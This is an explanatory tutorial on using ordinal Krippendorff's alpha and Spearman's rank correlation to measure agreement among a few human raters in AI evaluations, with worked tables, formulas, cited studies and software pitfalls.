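# Ordinal Krippendorff's Alpha and Spearman's Rank Correlation in AI Evaluations with Few Human Raters

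## What a small group of raters produces, and what can be asked of it

Inter-rater statistics summarise how closely several people match when they score the same things. They come from fields such as education and counselling psychology, where judges mark essays or rate therapists. People who evaluate generative AI models use them because a summary, a chatbot reply or a generated poster usually has no answer key, so somebody has to score it. The two that appear most often in small studies are ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, which measures whether raters give an output the same score or a nearby one, and Spearman's rank correlation, usually written rho, which measures whether two sets of scores put the outputs in the same order.

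The groups of raters behind these numbers are small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of generated text. Among the papers that gave a number of raters, the median was three; 32% used three and 20% used two. The median study covered 170 outputs, with a range from 10 to 23,040. Raters gave a binary judgement, such as pass or fail, in 26% of the papers and used a Likert scale, typically 1 to 5, in 22%. Only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported any measure of agreement, and none had calculated in advance how many outputs it needed. Medical studies have covered even fewer outputs. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024), a literature review, found that most had people rate 100 or fewer.

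*SocialPersona* (2026) includes a typical small rating study. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out a person's interests from social-media posts and use them in conversation. Three student annotators each scored the same 30 model responses from 0 to 5 on fluency, concreteness and coverage (whether the response takes up the user's actual interests). They received written scoring rules, did a practice round, and did not know which model had written each response. The whole exercise took about five annotator-hours.

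### The table of items by raters

A study like this produces a table with one row per rated item and one column per rater. Here is an invented example with eight outputs, three raters and a 1 to 5 scale.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

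Rater C is strict and scores every output exactly one point below A. A and B give the same score on five outputs and differ by one point on three, with neither rater consistently higher.

The simplest statistic for this table is percent agreement, the share of items rated by both raters that they scored the same. It is 62.5% for A and B and zero for A and C. But rho is higher for A and C. It is 1.0 for that pair, who order the outputs identically, and about 0.86 for A and B. Whether "the raters agreed well" is true of this panel therefore depends on the pair and the statistic.

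Percent agreement is easy to compute and explain (Stemler, 2004, *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*), and it is reasonable to report alongside other statistics. On its own, it overstates the raters' reliability because some matches happen by chance. For example, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each judged whether 30 responses committed a particular violation, with two people labelling each of 90 responses. Their yes-or-no labels matched 88.9% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was 0.76. These figures imply that people labelling at random with the same mix of yes and no would have matched on roughly 54% of the responses.

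Raters are more likely to agree by chance when nearly everything falls in one category. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had annotators record what papers in natural-language processing (NLP) disclose about their human raters. No paper in the hand-checked set disclosed the raters' political orientation, so the annotators agreed perfectly on that question. Their agreement isn't evidence that they would have caught a disclosure.

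Some researchers loosen percent agreement by counting scores within one point as a match. In the invented table, this raises agreement between A and C from 0% to 100%. High agreement of this kind means very little on a short scale, because most possible pairs of scores are within a point of each other. Stemler would be surprised by a figure below 90% on a scale of 1 to 4.

### What kind of number a score is

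The choice of statistic depends partly on what the ratings mean. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, use the standard three levels of measurement. Nominal data are categories without an order, such as whether an error concerns facts, tone or formatting. Ordinal data have an order, but the distances between neighbouring values are unknown. Interval data have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do.

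A Likert score is ordinal. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated images that contain a lot of text, gives its raters a typical scale, where 1 means severe failure, 2 major problems, 3 partial fulfilment, 4 mostly fulfilled requirements and 5 fully or almost fully fulfilled ones. The order is clear, but there is no particular reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

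Researchers average such scores anyway, which treats the steps as equal. *TextCanvasBench* averages three ratings per image and then averages four quality dimensions. Tinsley and Weiss accept the practice, citing earlier evidence that interval statistics work acceptably on ordinal ratings. They warn, however, that the result can misstate the relationship between raters when the steps are grossly unequal.

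A pass or fail rating is the simplest ordinal scale. It has only one step, so its steps can't be unequal, and two raters can disagree in only one way. The distinction between nominal, ordinal and interval scales therefore stops mattering. But a binary rating gives very little information about order, because it sorts the outputs into two groups and every output in a group ties with the others.

### Four questions that people run together

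**Agreement** is the extent to which raters give the same scores. It matters whenever a decision depends on the score itself. Suppose a team ships only outputs that score 4 or more. In the invented table, rater A passes four of the eight outputs and rater C passes two.

**Do they put the items in the same order?** If the team only wants the best two outputs, A and C pick the same ones and the gap between their scores is harmless. Tinsley and Weiss give a similar example in which three judges score ten counsellors on a nine-point scale, each judge always two points above the last. No two judges give a counsellor the same score, but all three order the counsellors identically. In their opposite example, the judges use only scores from 3 to 5, so their scores are close together, but they share almost no order. This could be because the counsellors really are alike or because the judges are misusing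 the scale, and the table alone is not enough to tell which. To find out, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the judges rate people known to differ.

**Would other raters reproduce the result?** Reliability, in the sense that matters for most published claims, is the degree to which other, equally qualified people would give the same ratings. (Tinsley and Weiss use "interrater reliability" for something closer to the question about order.) The intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. In their example of the judges two points apart, it is 1.00 if the analyst ignores the steady gaps between the judges and 0.18 if the analyst counts the gaps as error. Tinsley and Weiss recommend counting the gaps as error for anyone who wants to generalise to other judges, or to compare people rated by different judges.

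Raters are probably not interchangeable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which raters' demographic background affected judgements of offensiveness, and others in which their social and political attitudes affected judgements of sexism. Their own audit of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks published from 2018 to 2025 found that 18.7% reported how the raters were trained and 24.0% reported the raters' language proficiency. Studies that evaluate models documented their raters less fully than studies that build datasets. Without those details, a reader often cannot tell who the "equally qualified" replacements would be. Stemler treats reliability as a property of particular raters using a particular instrument at a particular time, so each new study has to show it again, even if the earlier result was well documented.

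**Do the ratings measure the right thing?** This is a question of validity, and alpha, rho and percent agreement cannot answer it. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. In *SocialPersona*, for example, raters judged coverage against a written profile of each user's interests, which a language model drafted and people then checked. If a profile had a user's interests wrong, three careful raters could agree perfectly on how well a response covered the wrong interests. Detecting that error would take evidence from outside the ratings table, such as asking the user.

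### Two sample sizes

The number of items and the number of raters in a rating study limit different conclusions. More items make it possible to estimate more precisely how these particular raters behave on this kind of material. More raters make it more likely that the result holds for people outside the study. The total number of ratings, even if large, is not enough to judge either conclusion.

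*TextCanvasBench* is a large study for the field. Six graduate students rated 900 images on four dimensions, with three students per image, for a total of 10,800 scores. The images come from only 100 prompts, each given to nine image generators, so they are not 900 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers properly accounted for this by resampling the 50 prompts in each language 20,000 times and recomputing the human ranking of the generators each time. Every resample used the same students' ratings, so the resulting interval shows how the ranking might vary with other prompts, but not with other students.

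It also matters whether raters score the same items. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) first had ten raters score 50 chatbot responses each, with no response going to more than one rater. This gave 500 rated responses but no way to measure agreement. The researchers then ran a second study in which three crowd workers rated each of 100 responses on a three-point scale. Alpha was 0.155, close to the zero expected from unrelated scores. They concluded that whether a chatbot uses its persona appropriately is inherently subjective. That may be right, but vague instructions or inattentive crowd workers could also produce an alpha this low.

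### What researchers use the numbers for

The most familiar use is to check the ratings before relying on them. In *SocialPersona*, ordinal alpha among the three raters was 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness and 0.65 for coverage, which fits the intuition that fluent writing is easier to recognise than relevant content.

Another use is comparing systems, where each row of data is a system instead of a single output. *TextCanvasBench* averages the human scores for each of its nine generators, ranks the generators, and compares that ranking with the one from its automatic scores. Rho was 0.983 in both English and Chinese, which with nine generators means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. This is a strong result about nine averages, each based on 150 ratings per dimension and language, but it is little evidence that the automatic score is right for any single image.

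The remaining use is checking an LLM judge, a large language model that scores outputs in place of people or alongside them. *SocialPersona* averaged its three raters' scores and correlated the averages with the scores of two such judges on the same 30 responses. For the better judge, GPT-5.5, rho ranged from 0.58 on coverage to 0.76 on fluency. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large NLP conference, that applied both people and LLM judges to the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Weaknesses in the human ratings matter more in this use because they also affect the assessment of the LLM judge.

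### Three views of a disagreement

How a researcher should handle rater C depends on the researcher's view of what raters are for, and Stemler sorts the statistics by that view. On the consensus view, raters who understand the scale should give an item the same score. C's strictness is then a fault to correct with clearer instructions or more training. Once the raters agree, they can divide the remaining items among themselves, because it no longer matters who scores which. Ordinal alpha fits this view, though it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

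On the consistency view, C's 4 can mean something different from A's, as long as C uses it the same way every time. The order of the scores matters more than their values, and anyone who needs comparable scores can add a point to C's. Rho is the usual statistic for this. Stemler cautions that it may not be acceptable for raters to hold different standards when the quality they are judging has some objective meaning.

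In the measurement view, every rater's scores carry information, including discrepant ones, and the analysis should keep track of who gave which score. James makes a related case for subjective tasks, where preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single correct answer. There is also a practical reason to track raters, even for people with no interest in differences of opinion. In the invented table, C scores every output, so C's strictness lowers each output's average by a third of a point and doesn't change the ranking. If the panel had split the work and C had scored only outputs 1 to 4, C's strictness would have lowered those four averages relative to the rest.

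## The case for agreement: how ordinal alpha works

When raters divide the items among themselves, anyone who uses their scores has to assume that another rater would have given roughly the same ones. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, designed alpha to test that assumption. He worked in content analysis, where trained people sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories that researchers then treat as data.

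In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) start from the problem that scores might reflect the items or the quirks of the people who scored them. Without an answer key, a researcher can't tell which from one person's scores, but can have several people score the same items separately. The more closely their scores match, and the more items they cover, the more plausible it is that a different group would have produced the same data. Hayes and Krippendorff call this reproducibility. They distinguish it from stability (whether a rater repeats their own scores on another day) and accuracy (whether scores match a known standard), and consider it arguably the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test.

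Matching scores support this conclusion only if all raters have the same instructions and work independently. The items should also be independent of one another and close to a random sample of the material in question, and other researchers should be able to find similar raters. Krippendorff's guide for users of a text-coding program, *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, adds that the investigator should write the instructions down without referring to the material that the raters will score.

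A small AI evaluation can easily break these conditions. If the three authors who wrote a rubric also do the rating, they share months of conversation that isn't in the rubric, so a high alpha among them is weak evidence that a newcomer with only the rubric would match them. If raters discuss the hard items before settling their scores, alpha mostly measures the agreement they reached through discussion.

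### Five criteria, and three measures that fail them

Hayes and Krippendorff list five properties that a good index of reliability should have:

1. It measures agreement among two or more raters who score each item separately. Its value doesn't depend on how many raters there are, on which rater is which, or on who happened to score which item.
2. It depends on the categories that raters actually used, and not on how many the scale offered.
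3. It has two fixed points with a clear meaning: 1 for perfect agreement, and 0 when the scores bear no statistical relation to the items.
4. It fits the level of measurement, so it neither ignores the order of the scores nor adds information that they don't contain.
5. Researchers know, or can compute, how much it varies from sample to sample.

In the following invented table, three raters score six outputs from 1 to 5. As in the earlier example, C scores every output one point below A.

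| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Three pairs of raters scoring six outputs give 18 comparisons. The scores match in six, so percent agreement is 33%. Hayes and Krippendorff reject this measure in nearly every respect. It handles only two raters at a time. It tends to fall as a scale gains categories, because exact matches become harder. A value of zero has no useful meaning, because even raters who ignored the items would sometimes match. Percent agreement also treats a one-point gap like a four-point gap, although every mismatch in this table is one point.

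*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes a small example that shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. Two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so two labels drawn at random from the pool would match about 56% of the time, and alpha is only 0.095.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance, but Hayes and Krippendorff object that it penalizes raters for agreeing on how often to use each category. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, whereas alpha uses the pooled scores of all raters. Suppose two raters give pass or fail to 20 outputs and match on 12. If each passes ten outputs, kappa is 0.20. If one passes 14 and the other passes six, kappa rises to 0.31, even though the raters now disagree about how many outputs deserve to pass. Nominal alpha is 0.22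 in both cases.

In the second version every disagreement goes the same way, so a single change to B's threshold might remove them all, and it is reasonable for kappa to give some credit for that. But a researcher who wants to know whether B can replace A without that change has good reason to prefer alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff also object that kappa takes only two raters and unordered categories, though the objection about categories doesn't apply to weighted versions of kappa, which give partial credit for near misses.

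**Cronbach's alpha** is a different statistic, despite the name. Researchers use it mostly to check whether the questions in a questionnaire move together. On the six outputs it is 0.98, although the raters' scores match a third of the time. It ignores C's strictness because a constant gap doesn't affect consistency, and it estimates the reliability of the average of all three raters instead of any one of them. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it for that purpose but object when people read it as evidence that raters agree.

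### Building the coefficient

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ among scores given to the same item with the expected disagreement $D_e$, the amount we would expect if scores were unrelated to items.

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The calculation starts with the pairable values, which are scores whose item has at least one other score. All 18 scores in the table are pairable. Each item contributes every ordered pair of scores from different raters, so a 2 and a 1 produce both a 2–1 pair and a 1–2 pair. An item with $m$ scores has $m(m-1)$ such pairs. Each pair receives a weight of $1/(m-1)$, so the item's total weight is $m$, or one unit per score. Without that weight, an item with four raters would count six times as much as an item with two.

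Output 1 has the scores 2, 2 and 1. Its six ordered pairs are two of 2–2, two of 2–1 and two of 1–2. Each pair counts as one half, so Output 1 adds 1 to each of the three matching cells in what Krippendorff calls the coincidence matrix. Adding the pairs from the other outputs in the same way completes the matrix.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
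| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The matches are on the diagonal and the mismatches are off it. The totals are the number of times the panel used each score: one 1, three 2s, five 3s, six 4s and three 5s. The matrix doesn't record who gave which score, so alpha treats raters as interchangeable.

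The next ingredient is a distance between scores. For nominal data the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, which makes alpha what *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of inconsistent LLM judges, describes as a chance-corrected proportion of exact agreement. For interval data it is the squared difference between the scores. For ordinal data Krippendorff defines the squared distance between a lower score $c$ and a higher score $k$ as

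$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \Big(\tfrac12 n_c + \sum_{c<g<k} n_g + \tfrac12 n_k\Big)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times the panel used score $g$. Krippendorff writes the same distance as the total count for all scores from $c$ to $k$, minus half the sum of the counts for $c$ and $k$. It helps to picture all 18 scores lined up from lowest to highest. The distance from one score to another is the number of places between the middle of one block and the middle of the other. From 3 to 4 it is half of the five 3s plus half of the six 4s, or 5.5. From 2 to 4 it is half of the three 2s, all five 3s and half of the six 4s, or 9.5. In effect, ordinal alpha replaces each score with its average rank in the pooled list and then treats those ranks as interval data.

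The remaining columns in the next table come from the coincidence matrix. "Observed" is the entry for that pair of scores, and "product" is their two totals multiplied, $n_c n_k$, which is proportional to how often the two scores would be paired by chance.

| Scores | Distance | Squared | Observed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 11.5 | 132.25 | 0 | 6 |
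| 1 and 5 | 16 | 256 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 and 4 | 9.5 | 90.25 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 and 5 | 14 | 196 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 5.5 | 30.25 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 and 5 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 2 | 18 |

Multiplying the squared distances by the observed entries and adding them up gives 4 + 16 + 60.5 + 40.5 = 121. Doing the same with the products gives 8,154. With $n$ for the number of pairable values, alpha is

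$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{\sum_{c<k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2}{\sum_{c<k} n_c n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2} = 1 - 17 \times \frac{121}{8154} \approx 0.75$$

The mean squared distance is about 13.4 between two scores for the same output and 53.3 between two scores picked at random from the pool. The first is about a quarter of the second, so alpha, which is one minus this ratio, is about three quarters.

The factor $n-1$ comes from how alpha defines chance. Alpha pairs scores without regard to item, drawing one from the pool and then another from the 17 that are left. Older coefficients such as Scott's pi in effect put the first score back before the second draw. This makes almost no difference with hundreds of scores, but with 18, multiplying by 18 instead of 17 would lower ordinal alpha to 0.73 and nominal alpha from 0.16 to 0.11.

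Ordinal alpha (0.75) and nominal alpha (0.16) differ only because the ordinal version accounts for how far apart the scores are. The nominal version counts all 12 mismatched comparisons as total failures. Each has a weight of one half, so together they add 6 to the numerator, and alpha is $1 - 17 \times 6/122 \approx 0.16$. The ordinal version penalizes the mismatches less because each is small compared with the spread of the outputs, which ran from poor to excellent. The ordinal version is the right one for a 1 to 5 quality score. Freelon (2013), in *ReCal OIR*, the documentation of an online calculator, calls the nominal treatment of such data inappropriately conservative.

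### What alpha counts as disagreement

C's strictness lowers ordinal alpha. Adding one point to each of C's scores, so that they equal A's, would raise alpha from 0.75 to 0.88. A researcher can't tell from alpha alone that about half of the disagreement was a steady gap, which they could have fixed by adding a sentence to the rubric or adjusting C's scores.

Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for the coefficient, gives a useful account of why. The interval version of alpha is the intraclass correlation for a simple model in which a score $Y_{ij}$ is an overall mean $\mu$, plus an effect $\tau_i$ of item $i$, plus an error $\varepsilon_{ij}$:

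$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\sigma_\tau^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the item effects and of the errors. The model has no term for the rater, so a strict rater's gap goes into the error along with carelessness and honest differences of opinion. Krippendorff considers this desirable. If the next panel might include another C, the gap is a real source of irreproducible scores, and the reliability estimate should reflect it when a researcher claims that any trained rater will do.

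The model is also a reason to keep squared differences in the distance function. Hughes found that absolute differences, which might seem more robust to outliers, bias alpha substantially downward.

A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance, for example because one of them has reversed the scale. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that testing whether alpha exceeds zero is beside the point, because researchers need evidence that agreement is tolerably close to perfect before they can trust the data. Raters can agree well above chance and still fall far short of that.

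They also note that with two raters and no ties, ordinal alpha equals Spearman's rho, though strictly this is true only in the limit of many items. Without ties, both raters assign the same set of ranks, so neither can be stricter or more lenient than the other. On a five-point scale, ties are unavoidable with more than five items, and raters can use different parts of the scale, so alpha and rho can differ.

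### Missing ratings

Few studies have every rater score every item, and alpha's handling of missing scores is one of the best practical reasons to use it. Alpha includes every item with at least two scores, and the weight $1/(m-1)$ adjusts for items having different numbers of raters. Krippendorff's own example has four observers and 12 items, with seven of the 48 cells empty. One of the 41 remaining scores is the only one for its item, so it is dropped and $n$ is 40. Alpha on these data is 0.743 if the scores are treated as nominal, 0.815 if ordinal and 0.849 if interval.

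A missing score can lower alpha even when it removes mismatches. If C had skipped output 1 in the six-item table, the panel would lose two of its 12 mismatches, but alpha would fall to 0.71. C's score of 1 was the lowest in the table, and without it the outputs look more alike, so the expected disagreement shrinks by more than the observed disagreement does.

Alpha also doesn't show whether ratings are missing in a pattern. If a strict rater scored only the weak outputs, the low scores could widen the spread between weak and strong outputs and even raise alpha. The usual protection is to assign items to raters at random.

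### The distance between two scores depends on the panel

Papers seldom mention that the ordinal distance between two scores depends on how often the panel used them. For neighbouring scores, the distance before squaring is the average of their two counts. In the six-item table, a disagreement between 3 and 4 has a squared distance of 30.25, while one between 1 and 2 has a squared distance of 4. The 3s and 4s are further apart only because the panel used them more.

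The same thing happens in Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, in which five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). The squared distance was 2,025 between 0 and 1, 2,704 between 1 and 2, and 1,190.25 between 2 and 3. A disagreement between competitive (2) and likely winner (3) counted less than half as much as one between the two middle categories because only 13 of the 159 ratings were "likely winner."

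These distances depend on the scores given to other items. Suppose the panel in the six-item table also scored four excellent outputs, and all three raters gave each of them a 5. The panel would then have used the score 5 fifteen times instead of three. A split between 4 and 5 would weigh 3.6 times as much as a split between 3 and 4, up from two thirds as much, even though the scores for the original six outputs stayed the same.

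One defence of this is that ordinal data have no built-in distances, and the ranks in the pooled scores are the only information available for setting them that doesn't assume equal steps. This approach also follows from the criterion that an index should depend on the categories in use. Krippendorff adds an unused category to one of his examples to show that it has no effect.

But this is hard to reconcile with Hayes and Krippendorff's claim that alpha values are fully comparable across different kinds of data. Ordinal alpha sets the distances between ratings from how often the panel used each one, so an alpha of 0.75 from one study and 0.80 from another are based on different distances. Interval alpha avoids this by treating the steps as equal, and the result is usually similar. The ordinal and interval versions are both 0.75 on the six outputs and both 0.76 on the 40 articles. In Krippendorff's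 12-item example they differ by 0.034, which is enough to matter if a study is near a cut-off.

Equal steps wouldn't make alphas fully comparable, though, because the expected disagreement depends on how varied the items are. The problem is easiest to see when researchers pool several qualities into one alpha. For example, two raters might score four outputs on fluency as 4–5, 5–4, 4–4 and 5–5, and on coverage as 1–2, 2–1, 1–1 and 2–2. Ordinal alpha is 0.125 for each quality, barely better than chance, but 0.81 for all eight pairs together. The pooled alpha is high mostly because both raters score coverage lower than fluency.

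An appendix to *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) has an explicit warning about this. The paper computes nominal alpha between human experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both across all 14 items and within each of the three categories. Because expected disagreement depends on how often each label occurs, the overall figure isn't a weighted or unweighted average of the category figures. The appendix includes a plan to report both the overall and category figures, which is good practice. When a paper gives one alpha for several scales, readers should suspect that it overstates agreement.

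### A recent use: 16 annotators and 390 double ratings

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) uses ordinal alpha in a setting that suits it well. The paper examines how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It covers 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 sources published after release, mostly by third parties. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 in each of seven categories. A 0 means that the report has no evaluation in that category, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand or reproduce the evaluation.

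Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports, mostly one person per report. To check the scores, the team drew random samples of items for a second, independent rating, with different pairs of annotators on different items. Alpha was 0.75 for 140 release-time items and 0.83 for 250 post-release items. Across all 390 items, the two scores matched exactly on 333 (85.4%) and were within one point on 375 (96.2%). Of the 15 larger gaps, two were the maximum of three points. Annotators discussed their disagreements afterwards, and a lead author settled them.

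Much of this follows Krippendorff's procedure. The annotators used the same written guide, rated independently and resolved disagreements only later. The sample for the reliability check was random. The check was also done for the right reason, since most of the dataset relies on a single annotator's score. Reporting exact and near matches beside alpha helps too, because alpha alone would not show that two annotators twice gave scores at opposite ends of the scale.

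However, the 140 release-time items aren't independent cases, because they are 20 models scored on seven categories each. An annotator who misread one company's report could get several items wrong. On a four-point scale, 96.2% agreement within one point is also less impressive than it looks, for the reason Stemler gives.

The two alphas probably don't measure disagreement on the same scale, either. Developers' release-time reports contained nothing on about two thirds of report-category pairs, so 0 was by far the most common score. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3. A disagreement between 0 and 1 would therefore count more in the release-time alpha than in the post-release one, and a disagreement between 2 and 3 would count less. The difference between 0.83 and 0.75 doesn't show that the annotators were more careful with one set than with the other.

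### What to check in the software

Most people compute alpha with a software package, and packages differ in ways that change the result, most importantly in the measurement level they use by default. The Python library NLTK uses a binary comparison unless the user supplies another distance, and Evalica's *Alpha* function defaults to nominal. The irr package for R also defaults to nominal, which R Documentation's *kripp.alpha* page lists first among the options. A researcher who passes the six-item table to any of these without changing the setting will get 0.16 and may conclude that the panel failed. On the 40 newspaper articles, the same mistake turns 0.76 into 0.48. Readers can't interpret a reported alpha unless the paper also states the measurement level.

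Setting the level to ordinal doesn't always give Krippendorff's ordinal alpha. Hughes lists an ordinal distance in which adjacent ranks are equally far apart, which is defensible but makes it the same as the interval distance. Researchers who write their own code can also make mistakes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models in scenarios about escalation and arms control, sensibly chooses a different distance for each type of data. But its printed ordinal formula subtracts half the difference of the two counts, where Krippendorff subtracts half their sum. The error may be only in the paper, but code that followed the printed formula would give 0.57 on the six outputs instead of 0.75.

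Missing values are the other common problem. ReCal OIR rejects any file with an empty cell, and Freelon advises users to delete every incomplete row first, which he thinks is acceptable when only a small share of the cells is blank. Otherwise, this can remove most or all of the data. Only two of the 40 newspaper articles had scores from all five observers, so 38 would be deleted. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, each double-rated item had scores from only two of the 16 annotators, so no items would remain. According to NLTK's documentation, every rater should score the same items, and there is only a "TODO" note where an explanation of missing data should be. The package that Hughes describes keeps every item with at least two scores, as Krippendorff's method requires.

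Software tools also differ in the table layout they require. The irr package and Evalica take one row per rater, while ReCal OIR and the package by Hughes take one row per item. If the table is the wrong way round, the software treats the six outputs as raters and the three raters as items, and it computes a coefficient (here, it would be 0.01) without giving an error or warning.

By comparison, correct setups give similar alphas. Freelon ran the same 20 items and three raters through three programs and got ordinal alphas of 0.6310 from ReCal OIR, 0.6309 from Hayes's macro for the statistics package SPSS, and 0.6280 from irr. A hand calculation gives 0.631.

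A single item can change alpha substantially in a small study. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, the four observers gave the sixth item four different scores, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Hughes calculated that leaving it out would raise nominal alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. Dropping an item to improve the number would be cheating, but items like this are worth reading because they often expose a gap in the instructions.

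Krippendorff's 12 items are also a good test for software that computes alpha, because the data are public and include missing cells. The ordinal setting should return 0.815. A result of 0.849 means the program calculated alpha as if the steps were equal, and 0.743 means it calculated alpha as if the categories had no order.

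## The case for order: how Spearman's rho works

When one rater consistently scores lower than the others, ordinal alpha counts the gap as disagreement, as Krippendorff intended. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) think this is often the wrong standard for judgements of language. Their earlier survey of 135 papers on natural language generation, the field that builds systems to produce text, found mostly low agreement.

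Amidei and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences in how people read. Judges bring their own background knowledge, education and preconceptions about language, and better instructions don't remove these differences. In a pilot study, the team went through several rounds of discussion and rewrote their guidelines, but some divergence always remained, although each judge applied their own reading of the criteria consistently. A judge who gives the wrong part of speech for a word has made a mistake, but two people can hold different and equally valid opinions about a text's fluency or usefulness. Amidei and colleagues also worry that removing these differences would lead developers to ignore how varied real readers are.

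They would rather ask whether one judge's scores predict another's, which is what correlation coefficients measure. The scores of a strict judge and a lenient one can differ on every output and still be highly correlated, as long as they rise and fall together.

Krippendorff had already rejected this approach because a correlation shows how well scores fit $Y = a + bX$, while a measure of agreement has to show how nearly $Y = X$. Amidei and colleagues quote this objection and accept the description, but dispute that an evaluation of language needs $Y = X$. Despite their title, they still recommend measuring agreement, in pilot studies to improve the guidelines and in the main study to show how far apart the judges' readings are. They would report correlation alongside it to show whether those readings are consistent with each other. Where the design allows, they would also have the same judges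 score some items again later.

The argument is convincing for raters who differ in strictness, but it doesn't cover all the variation the paper describes. A rater who likes short answers and one who likes thorough answers will often rank the same answers differently, so their correlation will be low. A low rho is therefore as ambiguous as a low alpha, since careless raters and raters with different tastes can both produce it.

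Another reason to compare order is that some pairs of scores don't share a scale. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) compares models' average scores from an LLM judge, which lie between 0 and 1, with their ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Those ratings are Elo scores, like those used in chess. Checking whether the two numbers agree would be meaningless, but rho can measure how similarly they rank the models.

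### Computing rho with tied scores

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Each rater's scores are ranked separately, from lowest to highest. Outputs that a rater scored the same share the average of the positions they cover, so two outputs tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. These are the ranks for the six outputs we used to compute alpha in the last section.

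| Output | A's score | A's rank | B's score | B's rank | C's score | C's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

With $R_i$ and $S_i$ for the ranks that two raters give to output $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ for their means,

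$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \; \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

For A and B, the numerator is 14.75. The sum of squared deviations is 16.5 for each rater, so rho is 14.75/16.5, or 0.89. A and C have identical ranks, so their rho is 1.00, and B and C also have a rho of 0.89.

Many textbooks give a shortcut that uses only the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each output:

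$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives this formula and correctly warns that it is exact only when there are no ties. The formula assumes that each rater's ranks have the same sum of squared deviations as the ranks 1 to $n$, which is $n(n^2-1)/12$. Each group of $t$ tied outputs reduces that sum by $(t^3-t)/12$.

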